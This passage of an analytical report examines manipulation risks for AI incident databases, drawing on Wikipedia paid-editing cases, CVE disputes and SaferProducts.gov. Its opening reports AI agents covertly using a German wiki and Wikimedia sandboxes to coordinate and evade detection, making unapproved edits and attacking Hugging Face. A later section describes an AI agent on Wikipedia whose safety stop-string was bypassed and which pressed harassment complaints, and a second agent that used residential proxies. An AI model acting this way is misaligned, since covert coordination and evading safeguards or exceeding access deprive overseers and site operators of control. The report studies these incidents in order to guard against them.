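Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks. According to Nolan, unnamed employees said they had known about the activity and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* also cites Reuters as reporting that company officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier.

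OpenAI at first told reporters that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not reviewed, and it disputed that the activity amounted to hacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*.

In a later statement, OpenAI acknowledged the incident and called it a case of misalignment, meaning the AI had not followed human intentions. The company compared the incident to others it had already disclosed and argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour. It promised to publish its own reporting framework within weeks.

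OpenAI also denied that its lawyers had pressured employees to stay silent, but this does not fully answer the allegation, which was about executives as Nolan describes it. OpenAI did not say what it had known about the wiki or when it had found out, so outsiders cannot tell how long it stayed silent. Its later confirmation and the visits to the wiki do fit Reuters' account.

OpenAI did inform one authority, the European Commission, which confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. Nolan reported that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. A database that relies on public sources can therefore miss an event even when a regulator has a report of it.

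The company's silence left a gap in coverage, but it was not strategic editing. The agents were not trying to change what readers believed about the company.

### From the wiki to the databases

Almost immediately after the story appeared in the press, the OECD's monitor added two duplicate records on 4 September, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026). Two days later it added *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), which combines the wiki incident with OpenAI agents' separate attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

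The first successful edit came 103 days before the first AIM record. Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar median delay, 117 days, among harms for which they knew both the start date and the date on the database record.

The wiki's moderators had seen unwanted pages in June, but someone still had to connect them to OpenAI and tell the public. Faster software could not have shortened the delay in those two steps. OpenAI was in the best position to take both, since it could compare the wiki with its own logs.

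Publicity then led to more discoveries. Volunteers began finding other affected sites within hours, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July to one of these sites, a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Others were simple text-sharing sites where agents had exchanged more than 100 messages. These traces had been public for months, but few people had reason to look for them or knew what they were.

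### What Wikimedia found on its own sites

The reports prompted the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, to search its records. It published the results on 5 October 2026 in a statement by Selena Deckelmann. The Foundation believed OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis, but not on pages general readers would see. Almost all the edits were in "sandboxes", where users can practise editing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Foundation Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the Foundation considered these potentially malicious. Nobody had sought the approval that Wikipedia requires for automated editing.

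The agents also tried and failed to compromise a public note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts. They made millions of automated requests for data, which may have contributed to a partial outage of a Wikimedia query service in May. The Foundation found no evidence that the agents had used its sites to coordinate or had compromised its systems or data.

In its statement, the Foundation attributed the activity to OpenAI less firmly than some headlines did. Holt (2026), in *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*, used "links", which is closer to the Foundation's "may have contributed". OpenAI did not respond to questions from Greig (2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*) about the findings, but the Foundation published a list of the edits, so outsiders can examine that part of its evidence.

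The agents did far less on Wikimedia's wikis than on DseWiki. Wikipedia's many volunteers may have deterred or blocked them, but the statement does not establish this, and the agents may have found a quieter site first. Even on Wikimedia's sites, the Foundation connected the edits to OpenAI only after others had exposed the agents elsewhere, and it complained about the effort the investigation had taken. Volunteers who check articles for errors may have little reason to study a practice page.

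### Edit histories and neglected sites

A public edit history can expose conduct that a company has not disclosed if the conduct leaves traces on someone else's site. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had also used a noticeboard, but it was on the company's own file-sharing service, so outsiders had no public history of those messages to search.

AI incident databases could similarly let outsiders check their records. The AIID already publishes dated copies of its data, and Chincholikar and Chawla used the copy from 27 July 2026. A researcher could compare two copies to find records that had disappeared or titles that had become milder. A full public history would be more useful if it also showed who made each change and why.

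An edit history is of little use if nobody reads it. The agents on DseWiki averaged over 350 edits a day, based on Reuters' total and the six weeks of activity that TechSpot described. A few moderators could delete pages, but they did not stop the agents or make the problem public. An open incident database with few active editors would have the same weakness.

The AIID reviews submissions before publishing them, so agents could not have published 15,000 entries there just by submitting them. They could have overwhelmed its editors, though, because one day of submissions at the DseWiki rate would equal about seven months of the database's normal growth. AIAAIC requires a name and email address, but this would slow mass submissions only if someone checked them. Limiting how many entries one source can submit per day would be an easy precaution, although agents with thousands of accounts could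 get around it.

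## Paid and automated editing on Wikipedia

Unlike OpenAI's agents on DseWiki, many people who edit Wikipedia want to change what readers believe, and some are paid to. Companies and governments have hired editors to make the articles about them more favorable, and volunteers and journalists have documented several cases in detail. These cases are the best available evidence of what a company with a stake in its coverage might try with an AI incident database.

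### How Wikipedia checks edits

Most changes to a Wikipedia article appear as soon as the editor saves them. Each article has a public history that lists every earlier version and the account that saved it, so anyone can compare two versions and restore the older one. Editors discuss disputed changes on the article's public talk page.

Editors can use sourcing rules to settle these disputes. Statements should rest on reliable published sources, and a company qualifies for its own article only if such sources have covered it in some depth. Volunteers patrol new articles and nominate weak ones for deletion.

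Wikipedia allows paid editing if the editor discloses it. The Wikimedia Foundation added this requirement to its terms of use in June 2014. Paid editors must disclose their "employer, client, and affiliation", for example on their user page, according to The Register's *Wikipedia insists paid editors reveal their bits in public* (2014). The Signpost (2014), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, reported that individual Wikimedia projects can adopt a different disclosure rule if their editors clearly agree on one. Under Wikipedia's conflict of interest guideline, people with a stake in an article can request changes on its talk page, where an independent editor can assess them.

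If one person seems to be running several accounts, known as sock puppets, other editors can ask for an investigation. A small group of vetted volunteers then uses the CheckUser tool to see each account's internet address and details of its browser and operating system. Accounts that match closely probably belong to the same person or office. Administrators can block them, but that person can still open new accounts on another computer.

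### Wiki-PR and its invented consensus

Wiki-PR, a Texas company founded in 2010, sold Wikipedia articles to businesses. Clients paid $500 to $1,000 for an article and $50 a month for monitoring, according to Owens in *The battle to destroy Wikipedia’s biggest sockpuppet army*. Most of the articles were flattering accounts of small companies or living people.

Editors began to uncover the network in August 2012, when someone nominated an article about CyberSafe, an English encryption company, for deletion. The article cited several news outlets, but an editor called DocTree opened the links and found that they covered internet security in general and contained little about CyberSafe. Several accounts then defended the article in the deletion debate, all with similar arguments. DocTree reported five accounts, and CheckUser showed that they belonged to a much larger group.

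More than 50 people contributed to the 13-month investigation. They confirmed 323 accounts as sock puppets and suspected another 84. News reports usually cite about 250, the number of accounts that Wikipedia's editors had blocked by October 2013. The oldest account dated from November 2008 and had made over 6,000 edits, so part of the network survived for almost five years.

CheckUser could link the accounts to one another but could not show who was paying for the edits. Owens found out by emailing a few dozen of the companies whose articles had disappeared. The four that replied had all hired Wiki-PR. Jordan French, its chief executive, said that the firm paid hundreds of real people and did not use sock puppets. Some of the accounts may have belonged to freelancers, but readers still had no way of knowing that anyone had paid for the articles.

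Wiki-PR also supplied its own sources. It offered to generate press coverage for clients who had too little to qualify for a Wikipedia article, and one client received seven articles this way. Some Wikipedia pages cited CNN for material from iReport, a section of CNN's website where the public could post unchecked stories.

The Foundation sent Wiki-PR a cease-and-desist letter in November 2013, but former employees said that Status Labs, another firm run by Wiki-PR's founders, continued to edit clients' articles.

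### Orangemoody and the sale of protection

In 2015 administrators blocked 381 accounts in a case they named Orangemoody, after the first account they identified. The Signpost's *Massive paid editing network unearthed on the English Wikipedia* (2015) describes how the operators searched rejected drafts for subjects who might pay. They used one set of accounts to improve the drafts, then contacted the subjects, posed as experienced Wikipedians, and offered to publish the articles for a fee.

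After payment, a second set of accounts moved the draft into the encyclopedia and marked it as reviewed, which steered the volunteer patrols away from it. These accounts had earned the necessary permissions by making many trivial edits. Later the operators asked the client for a further fee, $30 a month in the confirmed examples, to protect the article from vandalism and deletion. In several cases, other accounts in the ring had successfully requested the deletion of articles, perhaps to persuade clients that they needed protection.

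The ring was exposed because people complained about its demands for money, or about losing an article they had paid for. They complained in deletion debates, in emails to Wikipedia's support address and in messages to individual administrators. Investigators eventually connected the complaints and blocked all the accounts at once, and editors deleted 254 articles. Nobody caught the person or people behind the ring. The investigation took about two months, but how long the ring had been working is less clear than in the Wiki-PR case.

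The Signpost noted that no client was known to have come forward just to report paying for an article. Without the extortion, the ring might have continued unnoticed, because both the seller and the buyer had reason to keep quiet.

### Portland Communications and small changes

In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, reported in *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* that the public relations firm Portland Communications had commissioned undisclosed edits between 2016 and 2024. According to the article, Portland hired intermediaries because Wikipedians had caught the firm editing before. The beneficiaries reportedly included Qatar, one of Libya's rival governments, and AGRA, an African farming initiative backed by the Gates Foundation.

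For Qatar, the editors qualified negative press coverage or placed it below more favourable material in the years before the 2022 football World Cup. They also made references to a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen less prominent. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of industrial farming, reports in *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* that they removed criticism and independent evaluations of AGRA's results from its page.

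Wikipedia's editors had caught part of this operation and banned a network of 26 accounts on suspicion of paid editing. The link to Portland became public only after the Bureau spent months persuading former employees to talk. Six of them described the work for Qatar. The edit histories show what changed on the pages, but the claim that Portland paid for the changes depends on these unnamed witnesses.

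Portland denied the report. According to The Jerusalem Post, a spokesperson told the Guardian that Portland "does not have a relationship with the firm mentioned" and strictly follows the guidelines of all social media platforms. The present-tense statement leaves open whether Portland used the intermediary in the past. Neither Portland nor Qatar replied to the Bureau.

Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told the Bureau that small edits work because they are "hardly noticeable", according to Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026). French Wikipedians heard similar advice when they posed as customers of paid-editing firms, in an investigation that led to more than 200 blocked accounts. One agency said that moderators would restore any well-sourced criticism it deleted, so it proposed to hide the criticism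 inside new positive text, according to The Signpost's *News and notes* (2020).

After Elon Musk endorsed a post that used the Bureau's investigation to argue that Wikipedia is corrupt, the Bureau rejected that conclusion. It replied in *To put it simply, it’s hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia* that its reporting had shown how difficult secret paid editing is. That is fair for false statements, because another editor can ask for a source and delete the claim if there isn't one. But the Qatar edits mostly changed the order and emphasis of true statements, and sourcing rules do much less to prevent that.

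### Why nobody knows how common paid editing is

There appears to be no peer-reviewed estimate of how much of Wikipedia undisclosed paid editors have written. In the closest research, *Detecting Undisclosed Paid Editing in Wikipedia*, Joshi, Spezzano and colleagues (2020) trained software to detect such editing, using articles already known to be paid for. Given a random paid article and a random ordinary one, the software would rate the paid one as more suspicious 98% of the time. The equivalent figure for identifying paid editors was 94%.

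Even a good detector cannot easily measure prevalence. Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector catches 90% of paid articles, wrongly flags 2% of honest ones, and flags 4.7% of a random sample of Wikipedia. The true share of paid articles is then

(0.047 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) ≈ 3.1%.

However, researchers can measure the 90% only on paid articles that someone has already exposed. Skilled editors probably leave fewer signs. If the detector really catches only 30% of all paid articles, the same sample gives

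(0.047 − 0.02) ÷ (0.30 − 0.02) ≈ 9.6%.

The estimate triples although the detector flagged exactly the same articles.

In a discussion on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's site for tracking technical work, one participant guessed that 20% of Wikipedia's articles on corporations and living people had been paid for. The participant suggested that researchers could closely examine a random sample of articles on one subject. This would be slow, but it would not start from editors who had been careless enough to be noticed.

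The number of known cases is only a minimum, because most came to light through mistakes. Wiki-PR's accounts repeated one another's arguments, and Orangemoody's operators angered their customers. Smallbones (2020), in *Paid editing with political connections*, investigated a firm whose twelve sock puppets would probably have escaped notice without two minor editing errors. A consultant who uses one account, cites real newspapers and changes a few words a month would make none of these mistakes. The minimum is also slightly uncertain, because investigators sometimes block accounts on strong suspicion and may occasionally be wrong.

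### Text from language models

Wiki-PR needed people to write its articles and defend them in deletion debates. Language models can now do both cheaply and vary the wording of each comment, which removes one of the clues that exposed Wiki-PR.

On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia's volunteers adopted a rule against using language models to write or rewrite articles, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reported. Administrators had been receiving more and more complaints about such text. A large majority of the more than 40 editors who discussed the rule supported it, according to Adair (2026) in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The previous rule had banned only using AI to generate new articles from scratch.

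Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) describes two exceptions to the new rule. Editors may use a language model for translation, and they may use one to suggest basic corrections to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. The rule gives volunteers clear grounds to remove AI text, but they still have to recognise it.

The account TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia in early March and created several articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes the case most fully. Volunteers checking new articles suspected that AI had written them and raised the issue on 6 March. The account replied that it was an AI agent built on Anthropic's model Claude. An editor then posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety stop in Claude. The agent stopped posting, and another editor blocked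 the account.

A blocked account can usually still write on its own talk page. Several days later, the blocking editor asked about the agent's purpose, and the agent answered at length and named its supposed operator. The stop string no longer worked, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code. The agent then posted a complaint accusing an editor of incivility and harassment, and asked uninvolved editors to file it formally. Editors responded by blocking the agent from its talk page too.

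TomWikiAssist was an easy case. It admitted to being an AI agent, nobody has shown that it worked for a paying client, and it did little damage. Some editors suspected a human playing a prank. The agent was breaking the rules even before they became stricter. Editors identified it earlier that month, according to Gizmodo, and the older rule already covered new articles.

On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and used residential proxies. These services send traffic through household internet connections, which weakens CheckUser because a hundred accounts run from one office can appear to come from a hundred homes. An agent can also edit at the pace of a human hobbyist, so speed limits would not expose it.

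### Routes into an incident database

Much of what Wiki-PR and Portland's intermediaries did on Wikipedia would not work on a database that outsiders cannot edit. A company still has at least six ways to influence the AI incident databases, and review before publication blocks only some of them.

| Route | Does review before publication stop it? | What would help more |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a record | Yes for direct changes, no for requests to an editor | A public history of wording changes |
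| Supplying favourable sources | Only crude attempts | Checking who paid for or prompted a source |
| Submitting rivals' incidents | No, if the incidents are real | Publishing how each report arrived |
| Disputing classifications | No | Publishing disputes and their outcomes |
| Legal threats | No | Legal support and a public log of demands |
| Funding | No | Naming all funders and keeping them away from records |

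Editors offer the most protection against rewording, because a company that wants a softer title has to ask for one and give reasons. But an editor may still accept a reasonable-sounding phrase without noticing what it leaves out. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026), a test for AI agents, includes a constructed example in which a drug company's €4 million antitrust fine becomes a "negotiated agreement". The new wording looks suspicious only when a reviewer compares the page with those of other drug companies, which describe their penalties in full. An editor handling one request at a time would easily miss this. Editors could easily check for such changes by comparing the titles of similar incidents at different companies once a year.

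Supplying favourable sources is harder to stop, because a planted article can meet every formal requirement. The Signpost (2020), summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that Status Labs, a later firm run by Wiki-PR's founders, created fake news sites to push unflattering stories about clients out of Google's results. An AIID editor would probably reject an unknown site as the main source for a record, but paid articles in established outlets are harder to screen out. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (Papadogiannakis, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2026) examined advertisements that look like news stories, using 186,000 advertising links collected over five months. It found that problematic ones often obscure the notice that they are paid for.

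A company could seldom keep a serious incident out of the AIID this way, since one good independent report is enough for a record. It could more realistically shape the account of what went wrong, for instance by placing several articles that blame careless users. AIM has no editor to notice such a pattern. Its preference for highly ranked outlets excludes most fake sites but not sponsored articles in national newspapers. If the news feed passed on such an article without its sponsorship label, a language model would have to identify it as advertising from the text alone.

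A company could distort the databases by reporting only its rival's failures, even if every report were true. Suppose that two companies each have 200 incidents in the press, and that editors find 60 of each company's incidents on their own. One company's staff then submit 70 of the 140 incidents that the editors missed at the other. The database now shows 130 incidents for the rival and 60 for the company that submitted them, although both had 200. The editors would be right to accept every submission, because they check whether an incident is real and relevant, and the submitter's motive affects neither.

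This tactic is easiest to hide at the AIID, which accepts anonymous submissions. Analysts could partly protect themselves by excluding the AIID's anonymous reports, counting each company's incidents again, and checking whether the ranking changes.

Disputes about classification are often legitimate, so companies can easily use them as cover for pressure. A developer might argue that the harm would have happened without its system, that a customer had misused the product, or that the event was an issue and not an incident. The developer may be the only party with the logs to prove its claim, and editors can hardly ignore better evidence, but they can't easily verify it. The victim may not know that the record is under discussion. On Wikipedia, the argument would take place on a public talk page, where others could join in. A company can contact AIID staff privately, so the gatekept database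 is less transparent than Wikipedia in this respect.

A database with only two editors is also vulnerable to persistent complaints. TomWikiAssist's complaint cited several of Wikipedia's conduct rules and took its operator almost no effort. A company could use similar software to send polite, well-referenced letters contesting every record that names it, and the editors would have to spend time on each letter or stop reading them.

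Legal threats may work better against a gatekept database than against a wiki. Wikipedia articles are written by many volunteers, mostly under pseudonyms, whereas the AIID's editors work under their own names for a small non-profit. US law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but not for what their own staff write, and the AIID's editors write the titles and descriptions. Using words such as "allegedly" and linking to published reports lowers the risk of losing a case but doesn't remove the cost of defending one, so a small organisation might prefer to soften a title.

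Funding affects a database's priorities more than it affects any single record, and checking submissions would not reveal that influence. A funder would have little reason to ask a database to remove a record if it could achieve more by paying for work on deepfake scams rather than on the funder's own products.

People with no connection to the companies could also try a scheme like Orangemoody on AIID. A fraudster could tell a company that he has influence over its AIID records and charge a monthly fee to keep them mild. He could not keep that promise, because the editors control publication. But he could anonymously submit reports of the company's failures and then offer to make the submissions stop.

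### No documented attempts so far

No company is known to have tried to manipulate the AIID, AIAAIC or AIM through any of these routes. Perhaps none has tried. Until recently, companies had little reason to, since few customers or regulators looked at the databases.

But the lack of known cases is weak evidence that no one has tried, because an attempt would leave few public traces. Wikipedia's investigators could search edit histories, and thousands of volunteers might notice something odd. The incident databases do not publish rejected submissions or their correspondence with companies, and a successful request for milder wording would look like ordinary maintenance. An attempt would probably become known only if someone inside the company or the database spoke up, as Portland's former employees did.

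A short calculation shows how much the silence should change anyone's mind. Suppose that someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that at least one company has manipulated a database, and that such an attempt would have a 10% chance of becoming public. Having heard of no case, they should now put the chance at

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%.

If attempts had a 90% chance of becoming public, the same lack of reported cases would lower the estimate to about 2%. These numbers are invented to illustrate that a lack of reported cases is reassuring only if someone would probably have discovered any attempts.

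Researchers could look for manipulation more actively by copying the French Wikipedians. They could pose as AI companies, ask reputation-management firms whether they can alter or remove an incident record, and note the methods and prices the firms offer. With the agreement of a database's board, they could also send its editors a small number of slanted submissions and requests for milder titles, and count how many the editors accept.

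## Software-flaw and product-safety databases that give companies a formal say

A company that objects to an AIID record can send a statement or write to the editors, but it has no formal right of appeal. Two older American databases give companies a much more formal role. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme lets software makers catalogue security flaws in their own products. SaferProducts.gov, which publishes complaints about consumer products, gives manufacturers a fixed period to respond before a complaint appears.

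### How a software flaw gets its number

The CVE programme, one of the models for the AIID, gives each publicly known flaw a unique identifier so that people discussing and repairing it know they mean the same one. MITRE, an American non-profit, has run the programme since 1999, and the list has grown from 321 entries to over 300,000 (Rijo, 2026, *CVE*).

MITRE writes only a small part of the list. Nearly 500 organisations may issue identifiers, and many of them make the affected software. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a flaw normally goes through four steps.

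1. Someone finds the flaw and asks the most appropriate numbering authority for an identifier. This is often the product's maker, which has a right of first refusal.
2. The authority decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that someone could exploit to steal data, alter it or put a system out of action.
3. If it is, the authority reserves an identifier, often while the maker prepares a repair.
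4. The authority or another party makes the flaw public. Once the authority has disclosed the identifier, it has 72 hours to publish a record that names an affected product, describes the flaw and links to a public source.

A maker cannot block a record just by ignoring a request. If the flaw is already public and the maker refuses or fails to answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides whether it is a vulnerability and can have someone else assign it a number. If the flaw is not yet public and the maker denies it is a vulnerability, the finder has to open a dispute.

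Under the rules, other authorities should accept a maker's finding that a flaw exists, but anyone may challenge a maker's finding that none exists. An authority that cannot determine whether a flaw exists after a reasonable effort should issue the identifier.

Authorities are not allowed to reject a flaw just because the product uses AI, but most of the harms in the AIID would still not qualify. A chatbot that encourages self-harm or a hiring program that rejects qualified applicants can do great damage without anyone exploiting a security weakness.

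### Disputed and rejected records

An authority can reject a record if it duplicates another or if the flaw turns out not to be a vulnerability, but it must explain why. A disputed record stays on the list with a "disputed" tag and an explanation of the disagreement. The tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to the CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags*.

Tod Beardsley, a member of the programme's board, counted both outcomes in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026).

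| Year in the identifier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 31,103 | 38,912 | 40,480 |
| Tagged as disputed in January 2026 | 126 | 105 | 120 |
| Rejected after publication | 69 | 108 | 85 |
| Rejected after a dispute | 17 | 82 | 18 |

Fewer than one record in 200 carries the tag. Beardsley suggests that most records may be sound, or that disputing one may be so tiresome that few people bother. The CVE Program (2025) lent some support to the second explanation when it revised its dispute policy in July 2025 and acknowledged that many users had found the process complex and opaque.

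Beardsley concludes that the tag does not mean a record will be rejected, but his figures for 2024 support this less clearly. Of the 187 records from that year that were either still disputed or rejected after a dispute, 44% had been rejected, compared with 12% for 2023 and 13% for 2025. One authority withdrawing a large batch could explain the jump, but the totals don't show whether this happened.

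He could count rejected records at all only because the programme keeps the list in a public repository that stores earlier versions.

### When companies judge their own flaws

A software maker benefits from finding that a reported flaw is harmless, but it also has the source code, knows which versions contain the faulty part, and can usually test the report within hours. An outsider who assigns identification numbers to flaws without that knowledge can cause false alarms. This is one reason the makers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, became a numbering authority.

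The curl team won its first dispute. Stenberg, curl's founder, recounts in *a CVE dispute* that someone reported that curl could accept the wrong security certificate if a web address began with a dot. The internet's naming system doesn't allow such addresses, so an attack would need several unlikely conditions, and usually access to the victim's machine or network. The team fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to give it an identifier.

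The reporter took the refusal to MITRE, which asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June 2026. Curl gave much the same answer each time. On 24 June, more than four months after the dispute began, MITRE agreed that the bug was not a security vulnerability.

Stenberg also argues that needless records waste security teams' time. Curl has roughly thirty billion installations, and teams around the world check and update their copies after each new record. A less honest company could use the same argument to hide a serious flaw. In this case outsiders could check Stenberg's argument, because curl's code and its discussion with the reporter are public.

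Another dispute went against the software maker. According to CVE Board minutes, a researcher reported a suspected vulnerability to a vendor that assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own products. A second numbering authority took up the researcher's case with MITRE. The vendor initially disagreed with the second authority, which eventually published the record itself, about whether there was a vulnerability. The minutes name neither the vendor nor the flaw, so outsiders cannot judge whether the vendor made an honest mistake.

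Some disagreements come from company policy. MITRE (2026) notes that some companies issue identifiers only for flaws above a certain level of risk, and that MITRE can assign identifiers to the others after a valid dispute. MITRE describes itself as neutral and without commercial interests, but it knows less about the product than the company does and has limited time for each request.

These safeguards depend on somebody outside the company knowing about the flaw. The rules state only that a company "should" disclose a flaw it finds itself when the flaw could cause significant harm. If the company repairs the flaw quietly, there is no record to dispute. Likewise, the AIID has nothing to correct when an AI company keeps an incident secret.

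### Funding and backlog in 2026

The CVE programme depends heavily on one government customer. In April 2025, a $57.8 million contract between MITRE and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) nearly lapsed. CISA extended it for 11 months, to March 2026, The Record reported. According to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), the programme's board learned in January 2026 that funding would continue beyond March, and in September CISA said it would sustain the programme "into the foreseeable future".

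The agency making that promise has had its own budget cut. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported a proposal to write CISA's role in the vulnerability programme into law (*Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). Officials later warned Congress against rules too rigid to let the programme adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

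The federal money pays more for coordination than for writing records. US taxpayers funded about 2,264 new entries over roughly six months of 2025, or 9.6% of the total, according to The Record. Companies and other contributors produced the rest at their own expense. The AIID's two editors have no comparable source of labour, which is the strongest practical argument for giving companies a role despite their conflict of interest.

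Even this arrangement is struggling. The programme published over 67,000 records between January and mid-September 2026, a pace of more than 90,000 a year. In 2025 it had expected just over 45,000. AI tools that find flaws account for part of the rise.

The CVE Program (2026) says participants in a July 2026 forum reported large backlogs in checking, publishing and completing records. Their overall size is hard to establish. Caitlin Condon of the security firm VulnCheck told Starks that the programme could already measure many signs of quality but doesn't publish the results. Another expert, Tom Alrich, complained that a growing share of new records lack a machine-readable name for the affected software, so security tools cannot easily identify who is at risk.

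The National Vulnerability Database, a separate US government service that adds details such as severity to CVE records, is under similar pressure. Its submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. In August 2026 its operator was asking experts how AI might help, according to *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (todb, 2026).

### AI-written reports and the people who check them

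AI-written reports are easy to produce and can quickly exhaust the people who receive them, as the curl project found. For years it paid rewards for reports of genuine flaws. During 2025 it received a flood of reports that sounded plausible but described flaws that did not exist.

Stenberg tried several remedies, according to LWN. He added a question about AI use to the form, and reporters answered honestly three or four times before they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Publicly shaming them worked a little better, but not well enough, and curl ended its rewards at the start of February 2026.

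The junk reports then largely disappeared, but the workload remained heavy. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that 15–16% of submissions were real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the flood of junk, and that many others identified ordinary bugs. Almost all the reports now showed signs of AI use. By May the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*).

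The work of reviewing reports can grow even when the share that describe real flaws stays the same. Suppose a project used to receive 100 reports a year, of which 15 were real vulnerabilities. At 4.5 times the volume and the same share, it receives 450, of which about 68 are real and 382 are not. The team then has to examine and reject nearly 300 more invalid reports a year than before.

Stenberg works on curl full time and has paying customers, but many maintainers of free software are unpaid volunteers with less time to spare. At the forum in July, participants described duplicate reports, false alarms and burnout, and some reported ten times as many submissions as before. They also warned that a polished report is no longer a sign of a correct one. People who were struggling may have been more likely to attend, so the forum can't be used to judge how common these problems are. However,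 Stenberg heard similar accounts from people at more than two dozen other projects.

The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. The programme had reminded the team of its duty to respond within 72 hours in critical cases. Stenberg replied that a supervising organisation could issue any urgent identifiers, and Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, reports that none were needed. The team felt much better after the break. By October it had 22 more vulnerabilities to announce in a single release, one of high severity.

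### A deadline for manufacturers at SaferProducts.gov

SaferProducts.gov covers injuries and dangers from household products, such as toasters and cots. A 2008 act of Congress required the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to create the site, which opened in March 2011.

Consumers, government agencies, health professionals, child-care providers and public safety bodies such as fire services may submit reports. "Consumer" here includes a user's relatives, friends and lawyers, and anyone who saw the product in use. Submitters must describe the product and the harm or risk, name the manufacturer, give their contact details, and confirm that the report is true to the best of their knowledge. The public does not see submitters' names. The manufacturer receives a submitter's name and contact details only if the submitter agrees, and may use them only to verify the report.

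The Commission aims to send each eligible report to the manufacturer within five business days. The manufacturer can then comment and ask the Commission to publish the comment beside the report. Unless there is a valid objection, the Commission must publish the report by the tenth business day after sending it, even if the manufacturer has not replied.

A manufacturer can also claim that a report is materially inaccurate, but it bears the burden of proving that some of the information is false or misleading and important enough to affect a reasonable consumer's decisions about the product. A wrong brand name would normally qualify, while a trivial error in the description would not.

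If the Commission accepts the claim, it can correct the report, add information or decline to publish it. Congress amended the law in August 2011 to give the Commission up to five more days to decide before publication. If it still hasn't decided, it publishes the report and continues its review, and it can correct or remove the report later.

Because of the deadline, some reports appear before anyone has verified them, and the site must carry a notice that the Commission does not guarantee their accuracy. Manufacturers have reason to dislike the publication of unverified reports, since readers may remember the accusation and ignore the notice. But without a deadline, a company could keep a warning from consumers for months by prolonging a dispute over the report.

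### Company Doe v. Public Citizen

One manufacturer kept a report out of the database and, for a time, kept its name out of the court record. In 2011 a local government agency reported that an infant's death was connected with one of the company's products. The company told the Commission that the report was materially inaccurate. The Commission revised the report but still intended to publish it.

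In October 2011 the company sued the Commission in a federal court in Maryland. It argued that the report wrongly linked its product to the death, and that publication would unfairly damage its reputation and business. It also asked to sue as "Company Doe" and to keep the case files secret, arguing that winning would be pointless if the public could read the accusation in the court record.

Three consumer groups, including Public Citizen, objected to the secrecy. The judge took nine months to rule on their objection and kept the files sealed in the meantime. In July 2012 he ruled for the company on every main point. He blocked publication, finding the Commission's decision to publish arbitrary, and let the company remain anonymous. The public later received his opinion with large parts blacked out.

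The Commission dropped its appeal, but the consumer groups continued their appeal against the secrecy. In April 2014 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ruled that the sealing violated the public's First Amendment right of access to court records. The court held that a company's fear for its reputation was not a strong enough reason for secrecy, especially without evidence of damage. It also held that the judge should not have allowed the pseudonym, and ordered him to unseal the whole record.

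The appeal court did not reconsider whether the report was accurate, so the ban on publishing it in the database stood. Company Doe may well have been right about the report, and a database needs some way to keep out a false accusation about a child's death. But the secrecy was harder to defend, because for two and a half years after the company sued, outsiders could not examine the evidence or properly assess the judge's reasons for suppressing a government safety report.

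### What an AI incident database could copy

Several of these features need no legal powers. The AIID could notify each company named in a new record, give it perhaps ten business days to reply, and publish on schedule if it stayed silent. Software could send the notices, but the editors would have to read the replies. Companies have rarely sent the AIID statements unprompted, but a direct request with a deadline might produce more.

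The database could publish a company's reply beside the record, under the company's name, without changing anyone else's account. The CVE programme began testing something similar in May 2026, when six suppliers, including Microsoft and Cisco, became able to add their own data on how a flaw affects their products, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026).

A "disputed" tag would be useful where the evidence is unclear. If VulDB, one of the CVE numbering authorities, finds an objection reasonable, it flags the entry and publishes the objector's reasons. Publishing the reasons also lets readers see pressure on the editors. Some disputes never end, though, and minutes of the CVE Board record a disagreement over whether a panel should settle such cases or readers should see both views. Showing both views suits an AI incident database better, because it will often lack the evidence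 for a final ruling.

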